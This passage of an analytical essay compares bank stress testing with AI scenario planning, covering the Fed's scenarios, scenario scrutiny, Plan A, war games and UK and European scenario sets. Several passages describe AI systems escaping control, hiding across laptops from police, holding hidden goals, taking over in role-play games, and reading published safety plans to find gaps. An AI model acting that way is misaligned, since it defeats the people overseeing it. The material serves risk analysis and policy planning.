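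The limit is set as a distance rather than a probability because a probability limit would make the result depend on the number of variables. If the variables follow a normal distribution, a region that contains 95 percent of outcomes extends to a distance of 2.4 with two variables but to 6.4 with 28. Under a 95 percent limit, adding 26 variables that have no effect on the bank would therefore raise its "worst plausible loss" from about $42 billion to $109 billion. Under a fixed distance limit, adding them would not change the loss.

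Someone still has to choose k, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether 2 or 3 is severe enough. The distances are also only as reliable as the data used to calculate them. The Fed warns in its policy that past relationships between variables could change, and they are most likely to change in the kind of crisis the test is supposed to represent.

### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

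The search's one clear advantage over a recession written by hand is that it can turn up a danger the author wasn't thinking about. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows why that matters.

The bank had put a large part of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The Fed then raised its rate by more than four percentage points in a year. When new bonds pay more, old ones are worth less. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had recorded, a gap equal to nearly all of its equity of about $16 billion. In March it announced a loss on the sale of other bonds. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

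The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were both deep recessions with short-term interest rates close to zero. Falling rates raise the value of bonds a bank already owns. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of ten-year bonds that pay 1.5 percent a year. The bonds would be worth about $110 million if market rates fell to 0.5 percent, and about $80 million if rates rose to 4 percent. A test that included only the fall in rates would show the gain of about $10 million but not the loss of about $20 million.

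A better scenario would have helped prevent Silicon Valley Bank's collapse only if the Fed had applied it to the bank and counted the losses it produced. The bank had grown so quickly that it was not due to take the Fed's test until 2024. Banks of its size could also leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital, so even a scenario with rising rates might not have shown the problem in the capital ratio. And the bank failed because its depositors rushed to withdraw their money, which a test of capital does not measure.

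Interest rates fall again in the main scenario for 2026. The yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.1 percent to 2.3 percent, and the banks that count the resulting changes in bond values in their capital, by requirement or by choice, gain about $43 billion. The Fed says that lower long-term rates may help one bank and hurt another. Since 2022 it has also run extra scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one with high inflation and a weak economy. These are a sensible addition, but the scenario that determines how much capital banks must hold still describes only one kind of trouble.

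### Reverse stress tests

Another response is the reverse stress test, in which a bank assumes that it has collapsed and works back to the events that could have caused it. British regulators began requiring these tests after the financial crisis.

A reverse test starts with a given loss and finds the nearest scenario that would cause it, whereas an ordinary test finds the largest loss at a given distance. If the invented bank would fail after losing $51 billion, the nearest scenario that ruins it is at a distance of 51/17, or 3, with unemployment 5.3 points higher than expected and house prices 27 percent lower. If that distance were only 1, the bank would be in danger from quite ordinary bad luck.

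A bank can do the first half of this without any mathematics. Someone at Silicon Valley Bank who started from "we can't pay our depositors" would have had to ask what could make so many depositors leave at once. Nearly all of the deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies that knew one another, so a public loss on bonds was an obvious possible cause. A team that started from "there is a recession" would have had much less reason to think of that cause.

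Like a premortem, a reverse stress test is better for finding the causes of a failure than for judging how likely it is. The shortest distance helps in judging likelihood, but only where there are data to calculate it.

### Whether banks should see the test in advance

Banks had wanted to know more about the Fed's models for years, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them and on each year's scenario. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed the change. She complained that the tests had offered limited transparency, volatile results from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). According to a supporting statement from the Federal Reserve (2025), public comments would also improve the models.

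Barr cast the only dissenting vote. In the earlier speech he compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam, and gave an example of how banks might take advantage. In the late 2010s some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because hardly anyone expected such a recession, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they would not have protected the banks for long in a real recession, because renewing them would have become far too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

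Barr also expects banks to object to whatever makes the models harsh and keep quiet about whatever makes them lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test a little. If every bank manages its risks with the Fed's model in mind, they may all buy the same assets and overlook the same risks. He points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, whose official stress tests became formulaic before 2008 and failed to detect the growing danger. By his figures, three of the revised models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to a fourth model, for income, to offset most of that increase.

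The Fed finished the reform on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr again voting no. It will ask for comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level. Banks with large trading operations will also face two market shocks a year, and the worse one will count.

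A drawback of averaging is that it delays the buffer's full response to new risks. If a bank takes on new risks and its projected fall goes from 3 points to 5, its buffer will at first reflect a fall of only 4. The second market shock, however, strengthens the test, because it is harder to prepare cheaply for two different crises than for one.

Both sides have evidence. The contracts show that banks game a test they can predict, but the commenter who couldn't reproduce the Fed's numbers shows why outsiders should see the workings, as does the bug that titotal found in the *AI 2027* timelines model. Much of the conflict comes from using one test for two purposes. A test that sets how much capital a bank must hold has to be predictable enough to be fair, whereas a search for hidden weaknesses works better with some surprise. Barr would separate the two purposes by setting buffers through ordinary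 regulation and leaving supervisors free to vary the scenarios. He admits that the requirements would then be less closely fitted to each bank.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

An author of AI scenarios can state conditions as specifically as the Fed does. "A serious theft of AI technology" is too vague to test a plan against. The author could instead specify that a group with enough computing power to run 10,000 copies steals a named company's best model, and that the theft is discovered after 21 days. The numbers can be invented, like the Fed's 58 percent fall in share prices, as long as everyone who uses the scenario works with the same ones.

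The demand for consistency also applies to AI scenarios. If AI systems do most office work by 2028, then wages, tax revenue, electricity use and politics will have changed since 2026. An author who leaves them unchanged makes the same mistake as a stress test author who raises unemployment and forgets about house prices. Citadel Securities' best objection to the Citrini scenario concerned this kind of inconsistency, in its treatment of spending and output.

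The Fed also decides in advance what it will measure and what will follow from the result. A hospital could do the same for a scenario in which an AI-run attack disables its computers. It could measure how many days it can treat patients using paper records, and agree beforehand to buy more equipment if the answer is less than seven. Testing a whole AI policy is harder, because a single number can seldom show whether the policy worked.

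Much of the rest depends on historical data that AI scenarios lack. The Fed could begin with three earlier crashes in which share prices fell by 46 to 48 percent. No AI takeover has happened, so there are no expected values or correlations from which to calculate a distance, and calling a takeover story "three standard deviations out" would be meaningless. Fraud and cyberattacks have a longer record, so misuse scenarios are a little easier to calibrate, at least until AI changes what attackers can do.

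Banks also have balance sheets, which value loans, bonds and buildings in dollars, so one can subtract losses from the total. An AI company has no such account of its safety. It may have a security team, a set of tests for dishonest behaviour and a way to shut its systems down, but there is no common unit for adding these up or measuring how much would be left after a shock.

AI scenarios also lack a known loss function, the rule that turns conditions into damage. The Fed can estimate from past downturns that banks would lose about 17 percent of their credit card balances in its hypothetical recession, but nobody can estimate in the same way how much more likely a disaster becomes when an AI company's lead over its rivals shrinks from six months to three. This is less of a problem for a reverse test, because a team can start from "we can no longer shut the system down" and look for causes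 without quantifying them.

Finally, banks may game the scenario, but the Fed's decision to publish it won't change how unemployment rises in a recession. By contrast, a thief or a misaligned AI system could read a company's safety plan and look for whatever it leaves out.

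## Using a scenario to test an AI policy or plan

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends that supporters of an AI policy test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. By equilibrium the project means that every government, company and official has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If someone in the story could gain an obvious advantage, the writer should either let them take it or explain why they don't.

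The project treats this as a minimum standard. An author who can't write such a story has a serious problem, but writing one doesn't show that the policy is good. Similarly, a client might require a blueprint and structural calculations from builders, but wouldn't hire every builder who sent them.

### Weak points that a story can expose

Some proposals express support for a value, such as democracy, but contain hardly any plan to test. Writing such a proposal out as a story shows which details are missing. Few people would object to "democratic, multinational development of AGI", but anyone who writes a story about it has to decide which countries take part, how they vote and what happens to a company that refuses to join.

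Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs, so a politician might propose retraining programmes for people who lose their jobs to AI. In a scenario where AI can do all office work as well as people can, the office workers retrain for manual jobs, and the author has to say how long the automated researchers take to build robots that can do those jobs too. If the robots take three years and the retraining takes two, each worker gets one year in the new job.

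A scenario also has to describe what happens after a strategy achieves its goal. Many AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI. The writer Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the United States would do next, in the year or so before China catches up. It could sabotage Chinese computers, license the technology to China, or just enjoy the economic growth until its lead runs out. These are very different policies, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which one to follow.

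Optimistic assumptions are harder for an author to notice, because they are often about what other people don't do. In a story about an international agreement on AI safety, countries that were racing the day before may sign it and then never try to evade it. The project suggests finding such assumptions by asking "what if?" questions, such as "What if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator?"

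### The pause that needed inspectors first

The project's best example comes from its own draft of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, the team saw that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides were keeping to it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now, because any device that inspectors need when the pause begins has to go into development well before then.

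Some invented numbers show why the order matters. Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating on the pause if nobody notices and loses 30 if the other side finds out. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth

10(1 − d) − 30d = 10 − 40d,

so it pays whenever d is below 25 percent. If the countries sign before they have any way to check, d may be close to zero, and both have a reason to cheat from the first day.

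Kokotajlo has since explained that the technology isn't strictly necessary. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he points out that inspectors could visit the data centres today and check by hand that the chips are cold and switched off. But then the chips couldn't serve customers, and getting new, monitored data centres working would take perhaps 6 to 18 months, even with a crash programme. If engineers had already built kits that let existing chips serve customers but not train large models, most of the business could continue. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A pause was therefore still possible without the technology, but the draft had uncovered an expensive delay that governments could avoid by starting early.

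This is one case, reported by people who are promoting the method. An arms control specialist might have told them to think about inspection first, without writing a scenario. But they know the subject well and still noticed the problem only when they had to put the events in order.

### Liability law and other partial measures

A plan can also be consistent and realistic but miss the main problem. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster and doesn't know whether it is aligned. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma, because the threat of a lawsuit has little effect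 on a company that expects either to win the race or to lose control of everything.

A supporter of liability law could object that the scenario is the wrong one. If the main danger is criminals using AI, the courts will still be there afterwards, so companies will have a reason to be careful. The project accepts this, and thinks it is useful for people to learn that they disagree about which future is likely. It criticizes people who do expect a race and misaligned AI but recommend liability law anyway.

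Supporters could also say that liability law is meant to address one part of the problem within a larger package, not to stop a race. The project accepts this too, and says that scenario scrutiny works best on plans that are supposed to solve the whole problem. But it suggests a version for partial measures. The author looks for a story in which the measure makes a difference, then asks how likely that story is and how far it departs from the future the author expects. For example, it would take few strange events for an insurer to make a company delay a model that could help people grow dangerous viruses. But for a court to stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4, a judge would have to understand the danger and rule within two months.

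This seems a fair way to treat partial measures, as long as critics also test them together. Liability law, security rules and whistleblower protection might change the ending of *AI 2027* in combination even if none of them would alone. Removing a scenario's features one at a time has a similar problem, because a feature can look incidental when another would produce the same result.

### What the method costs

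The project acknowledges several drawbacks of using a story. A story can follow only one path, so its author can't easily write that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability" and then continue. Readers also can't tell which details the plan depends on, so they may argue about trivial ones. Footnotes and supplements help. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official needs the list as well.

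A concrete story can give its author false confidence because it feels complete even where the author has skipped over something confusing. The project thinks that abstract arguments hide more confusion than stories do, and that outside reviewers can find much of the confusion that remains in a story. It regards anchoring on a single scenario as perhaps the biggest risk, partly because writing a scenario out can make it feel more likely. A policy should therefore also work in other plausible futures.

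Scenario scrutiny requires a story in which the plan succeeds, and Tversky and Kahneman warned that success stories are easy to overrate. After writing one, an author should probably write at least one equally detailed story in which the plan fails, starting from the step that seemed easiest.

### Leaders who don't follow their incentives

One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that the equilibrium question makes little sense when leaders act on ego or whim. The reader gave President Trump's tariffs as an example, and predicted that a personal insult from Xi Jinping on television would change American AI policy a great deal without changing the country's interests.

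The reply was that the question is only a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives favor, that counts against the plan, but its author can still argue that the actor probably will behave that way. This answers the objection well enough. An author who expects a president to be irrational in a helpful way should say so, so that readers can judge whether relying on that is reasonable.

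Every concrete scenario makes assumptions about who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them and who obeys without being forced to. Another reader thought that in many scenarios no one has the authority to order a pause or enforce it, a problem that better psychology wouldn't solve. Authors can check for this by naming, at each important step, who signs the order and which law allows it.

### Plan A

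In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full example of a plan in story form. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the plan is named Plan A. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments require AI developers to publish their research, so that each country can see what the other is doing and more companies can catch up. New data centres are built where the other country could destroy them without starting a war if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, apart from the main recommendations, nearly everything in the story is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them.

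Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, explains an exception to the equilibrium rule. The authors had the American government make only good choices, while everyone else follows their incentives and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. They needed some exception like this, because a plan for the American government has to assume that the government carries it out. The story can therefore test whether Plan A would work if the government adopted it, but not whether the government would adopt it. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent. One reader objected that the story never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, although politicians would have strong motives for one. If that is right, the authors missed a move that they should have found by following their own method.

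Kokotajlo has already changed the plan, and he credits the change mostly to feedback from others. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. One reason is that the agreement in the story begins in 2029, but his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his own forecast the agreement is about as likely as not to come too late. His experience suggests that an author can spend a year on a scenario and still need outsiders to find a problem with its dates.

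A follow-up post, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan piles up "dry tinder". The world keeps building computers during the slowdown, so if the agreement broke down, developers could use far more computing power than they had before. A different version of the plan would limit the number of chips instead. The post also says that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. Until somebody writes them, comparisons will be unreliable, because Plan A's detail lets critics see its difficulties but may also make it more convincing than a rival that would work better.

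### Whether a scenario would change the decision

A planner can't work through every possible future, so they need a test for choosing which scenarios to consider. A scenario is useful if taking it seriously would change how the planner ranks the options. A likely and frightening scenario can still fail this test if the planner would do the same thing either way.

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours two examples of beliefs that could change which plan he supports. If he became convinced that countries could keep an agreement for decades, he might prefer "Plan S", a complete shutdown of frontier AI development. If a ten-year slowdown would mean simply trusting the Chinese government not to take over the world, he would want something faster than Plan A. A story about how a long treaty survives three changes of president would therefore be worth writing, because it could help readers decide which plan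 to support.

Suppose a government can carry on as it is, prepare for a pause by training inspectors and building monitoring devices, or pause AI development now. It is considering three scenarios. In the first, AI progress stalls without government action. In the second, AI systems escape human control unless somebody slows their development. In the third, a rival country runs a secret AI project regardless of what it has promised. The table gives an invented payoff, from 0 to 100, for each option in each scenario.

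The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the option does than the best option in the same scenario:

regret = best payoff in the scenario − payoff of this option.

| Option | Progress stalls | AI escapes control | Rival's secret project | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 100 (0) | 0 (90) | 75 (5) | 90 |
| Prepare | 90 (10) | 50 (40) | 80 (0) | **40** |
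| Pause now | 65 (35) | 90 (0) | 20 (60) | 60 |

A cautious government might choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here the government would prepare, because preparing is never more than 40 points worse than the best choice.

Suppose an adviser dismisses the escape as science fiction and deletes its column. The largest regrets become 5 for carrying on, 10 for preparing and 60 for pausing, so the government carries on. If the adviser deletes the secret project instead, the largest regrets are 90, 40 and 35, and the government pauses. Deleting only the stall leaves 90, 40 and 60, and the government still prepares. So the escape and the secret project matter to this decision, but the stall doesn't, even if it is the most likely of the three.

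These results depend on the payoffs chosen. With the secret project removed, pausing beats preparing by 5 points, and a slightly lower payoff for pausing when progress stalls would put preparing ahead. The rule also ignores probability, so someone could sway the decision by adding a far-fetched scenario to the table. Each step of a scenario should therefore have some evidence behind it before the scenario is included.

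A government can choose better if it is willing to use rough probabilities. Suppose it gives the secret project a 10 percent chance and divides the other 90 percent between the escape and the stall. Carrying on then has the best average outcome if the chance of an escape is below about 14 percent, preparing is best between 14 and 44 percent, and pausing is best above that. Two officials who put the chance at 20 and 40 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because preparing is best at both estimates.

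*AI Preparedness*, a report by the European think tank CFG, applies the same general idea to real policies. It starts with five paths AI might take, ranging from a plateau in progress to systems that automate their own improvement, and picks out twenty options for Europe. The think tank worries that a government that bets heavily on one path will be unprepared for the others.

### Giving the characters to other people

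Whoever writes a scenario decides what everyone in it does, so a plan may succeed only because nobody in the story tries hard to defeat it. In a role-play exercise, different people play the governments and companies, and each looks for an advantage. The AI Futures Project finds its own exercise useful partly for this reason.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares role-play with other ways of thinking about the future of AI. Novels and films have to entertain and tend to turn AI into robots. Experts working alone see only part of the problem and tend to predict badly. Avin considers role-plays and similar group exercises perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and use good data. This work led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act for states such as the United States and China and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Exploring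 AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) draws on the first 30 game events and describes the aim as finding plausible futures, critical decisions and gaps in research.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's choice is some evidence that people in that position find an export ban tempting. Because the moderator decided the consequences, the game is no evidence that a ban would lead to an invasion.

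Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China usually race, American companies race one another, and the president competes with the companies for power. Other countries are slow to recognize what is happening. By the end, people have usually put AI systems in charge of so much that the systems could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, the AI systems of several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the human players told them to go faster.

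Three or four games unexpectedly reached the same situation, in which an AI system had escaped and was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. The escape had frightened governments into shutting down most data centres and starting again under an international agreement, while one or both of the great powers kept a small secret project going. The players ran out of time before finding out who would win. Nobody wrote this situation in advance, so it is something a planner could learn from a game.

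The games can't show how likely a takeover is. The person playing the AI systems usually decides whether they are aligned, so the number of takeovers partly reflects what those players believe. The games also resemble *AI 2027* because, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, the team used some of them to write it.

About ten games started instead from an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. That is encouraging, but the agreement is one of the hardest parts of the plan, and these players didn't have to negotiate it. Ten good outcomes can't show that a plan is safe, but a single game can reveal a way for it to fail, so the failures may be more informative. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without requiring developers to publish their research. Safety research made little progress, a new administration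 lifted the limits, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

RAND runs shorter exercises for officials and other experts. By October 2025, according to Girven, its team had run 52 two-hour games based on nine AGI crises, with more than 1,400 player hours in all, or about 13 players a game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, which the team ran four times, in which players advise the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Governments can act on that finding by improving their ability to trace attacks, even if they think this particular attack is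 unlikely.

The results of an exercise also depend on who takes part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Officials like these can say which ministry would make a decision in a real crisis, whereas AI researchers would have to guess. But even officials know that the crisis will end with the session, so they can decide to shut down every data centre without facing the consequences.

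A fairer test of a policy would compare games that differ only in that policy. Organisers could give half the groups working inspection devices at the start and the other half none, assign players at random, and fix in advance how the moderator decides whether cheating is detected. If the groups with devices reached agreements more often, that would be evidence about how the devices affect bargaining, but engineers would still have to find out whether real devices work.

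## Choosing a set of scenarios and deciding whether to give probabilities

A plan can do well in one scenario and badly in another. In the regret example, whether the government carried on, prepared or paused depended on which scenario its adviser deleted, so whoever picks the scenarios can determine the decision before anyone compares the options. A planner therefore needs a set of scenarios and some reason to think it covers the futures that matter.

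### How the UK government built its set

The UK Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, wrote its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit, after consulting more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the five stories. An account of how the office arrived at them appears in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the updated set:

1. Pick the factors that matter most for the future of AI and are also very uncertain. There were five: what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how far countries cooperate.
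2. Give each factor two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five factors with two outcomes each make 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
3. Test each outcome against every other and discard the combinations that don't fit together. This left 13.
4. Have experts vote for the five most diverse and informative.

The third step depends on a few judgements, each of which can rule out many futures. If the team decides that two outcomes can't occur together, it discards the 8 of 32 combinations that contain both, so one mistaken judgement would remove a quarter of the possible futures. In the last step the experts voted for variety, so the five futures they chose are not necessarily the most likely.

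GO-Science scored each story from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five factors, and anyone can use the scores to look for gaps.

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Cooperation | Capability | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
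| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Safety is poor in both scenarios with wide access to AI and good in all three with narrow access. If a policy fails in the first group and works in the second, a planner can't tell whether access or safety made the difference. Cooperation never rises above 3. GO-Science left out largely favourable futures because it wanted to test policies against difficult conditions and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. That is reasonable for a stress test, but a planner can't use these scenarios to tell whether a policy would waste an opportunity if other countries proved easy to work with.

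The June 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth factor, separate from how much people use AI. It again has five scenarios. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and speeds up sharply in "Take-Off". GO-Science added "Augmented Growth", an economic boom in which people still oversee most tasks, to balance the risks with more opportunities. In "Take-Off", narrow access no longer goes with safety, because the United States controls access to the leading systems but those systems have hidden goals of their own. The scenario with the widest access, "Open Frontier", still has weak security, so neither set can be used to test a policy against AI that is both very open and safe.

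Five scenarios can't cover every combination of factors, because six factors scored from 1 to 5 have 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A planner can only check for missing combinations that matter to a particular policy, and write another scenario if they find one.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that wrote *AI Preparedness*, also published *The future of AI*, a set of five core scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", for example, a leading company makes one last attempt at a breakthrough in 2027, with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the results disappoint, AI shares crash, and AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it to hack on a huge scale.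 The two endings share everything up to the training run, so a reader can see which event separates them.

To build its set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those that were mostly causes or effects of the others. Each of the nine is either true or false, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the scenarios with comments from 20 experts.

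The Centre published some of its reasons for discarding combinations, so readers can check them. It assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer can't be a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China is under a year. But a Chinese developer with a year's lead would meet both conditions as the Centre defines them, so the Centre also excluded futures in which China is well ahead. It also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. That is a fair way to choose stories, but it means the set isn't evidence that open models lead to misuse.

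The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the Centre drew on *AI 2027* for its estimates of computing power. Any resemblance between the Centre's "Take-off" scenario and *AI 2027* is therefore not independent support for either.

### What a planner loses without likelihoods

GO-Science puts the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its work. It argues that when people don't know the range of possible outcomes, they can't remove the uncertainty by collecting data or calculating probabilities. The design of the scenarios also makes probabilities hard to assign. The scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to combine parts of several, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. They also assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI, which GO-Science itself calls implausible. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods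 but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each path and the decisions leading to it, rather than which path was most likely.

If a report leaves out probabilities, readers may still assign their own. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £2 billion and would save £6 billion if AI displaced workers on a large scale, but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth funding if the chance of large-scale displacement is above one in three. Displacement is widespread in two of the five UK scenarios from 2026, "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". A minister who treats the five as equally likely will put the chance at 40 percent and approve the scheme, even though the number of scenarios reflects only what the authors thought worth describing. Counting can also give different results for different sets of scenarios. AI progress slows in two of the five UK scenarios but reaches a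 plateau in only one of the Centre's five, so a reader who counts will get 40 percent from the first set and 20 percent from the second.

The British government publishes rough likelihoods for other dangers in its National Risk Register, which sorts threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks into broad bands of likelihood and impact. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places this method between numerical estimates and verbal descriptions. There is less experience of misaligned AI than of pandemics, but a wide band can at least show the resulting uncertainty.

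### Storytellers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes attaching a probability and a cost to every catastrophe that a storyteller can describe. It divides possible catastrophes into three groups, which are those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. An analyst who studies only past catastrophes will assume that the worst so far is about as bad as things can get. Writing stories moves catastrophes from the first group to the second, where people can start to estimate their probability and cost.

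In one proposal, a team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, the people at insurance companies who estimate how likely and how costly a loss will be. The team combines their estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and writes another story. Each story should include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster by acting differently, so that it also suggests a precaution.

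Insurers already do part of this. In 2024 an American government programme for terrorism insurance asked them to estimate their losses from a specific attack on a specific city. The description gave the place, the hour, the wind and a date in September 2023, which had already passed without any such attack. The answers could still show whether a company had insured too much property in one district. The exercise covered only losses, and Carpenter and colleagues add the harder question of how likely the event is.

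### Their model with numbers

Their mathematics builds on a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process, in which catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate. If N(t) catastrophes happen by time t and they cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

With an average of λ catastrophes a year and an average cost of ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ.

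Suppose there were two serious AI incidents in the past ten years, one costing $1 billion and the other $5 billion. The rate is 0.2 a year and the average cost is $3 billion, so the expected loss is $0.6 billion a year. A storyteller then describes an AI-run attack on a power grid, which has never happened. The underwriters give it a 1 percent chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, which adds 0.01 × 50, or $0.5 billion. The combined estimate is

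0.6 + 0.5 = $1.1 billion a year.

Someone who uses only the observed events stays at $0.6 billion. If an analyst hears about some of the imagined danger anyway, and picks up a share π of it, the difference from the combined estimate is

(π − 1) × λξ,

where λ and ξ now describe the imagined catastrophe. With π at 0.2, the difference is −0.8 × 0.5, or −$0.4 billion, and the analyst's estimate is $0.7 billion.

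The imagined attack has a larger effect on how much losses vary from year to year. The standard deviation of the yearly loss rises from about $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion. An insurer deciding how much money to keep in reserve would care more about this variation than about the average.

Carpenter and colleagues call the difference a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate, not the true expected loss. If the real chance of the grid attack is 0.1 percent a year, the true expected loss is $0.65 billion. The estimate of the analyst who ignored the story is then $0.05 billion too low, while the combined estimate is $0.45 billion too high. Their model allows for mistakes about the cost of an imagined catastrophe but assumes that these average out to zero, which nobody has shown to be true of underwriters' mistakes about AI.

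It is also unclear whether the underwriters should price the exact story or the whole family of grid attacks. The exact story, down to the hour and the wind, has almost no chance of happening, so pricing it would add almost nothing to the total. If they price the family, the next story about a grid attack must not add the same 1 percent again. Carpenter and colleagues note that risks can be added only if the events do not overlap. The team therefore has to define the families before it collects any numbers, and treat each story as an example of one.

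### Why the writer should not set the odds

Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and a separate group to estimate their probabilities, so that the second group is free to judge a frightening scenario nearly impossible. They are partly concerned with a regulator that would delay or ban an AI system if its expected harm exceeded some limit. If the same anxious people wrote a scenario and estimated its probability, they could overestimate it, and a single far-fetched catastrophe could push the expected harm over that limit.

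The experiments on imagined events support the separation, since people who have pictured or explained an outcome tend to think it more likely. But the underwriters still have to read the story, so it would help if they first estimated the probability of the whole family of scenarios.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their proposal. Real attacks may come in clusters, for example after somebody discovers a new weakness, but their model treats each attack as unrelated to the last. Criminals or misaligned AI systems could also read the published stories and choose an attack that nobody has prepared for. They suggest keeping some stories private, but then fewer people can check them.

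### Turning a scenario into an estimate

Researchers who model AI risk have begun to combine scenarios and numerical estimates in more detail. Touzet and colleagues argue that each is inadequate without the other. People who make estimates without a scenario tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, such as benchmark scores, and people who write scenarios without estimates can't tell which danger should get funding.

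Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a scenario down into parts that experts can estimate. For a cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is roughly

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

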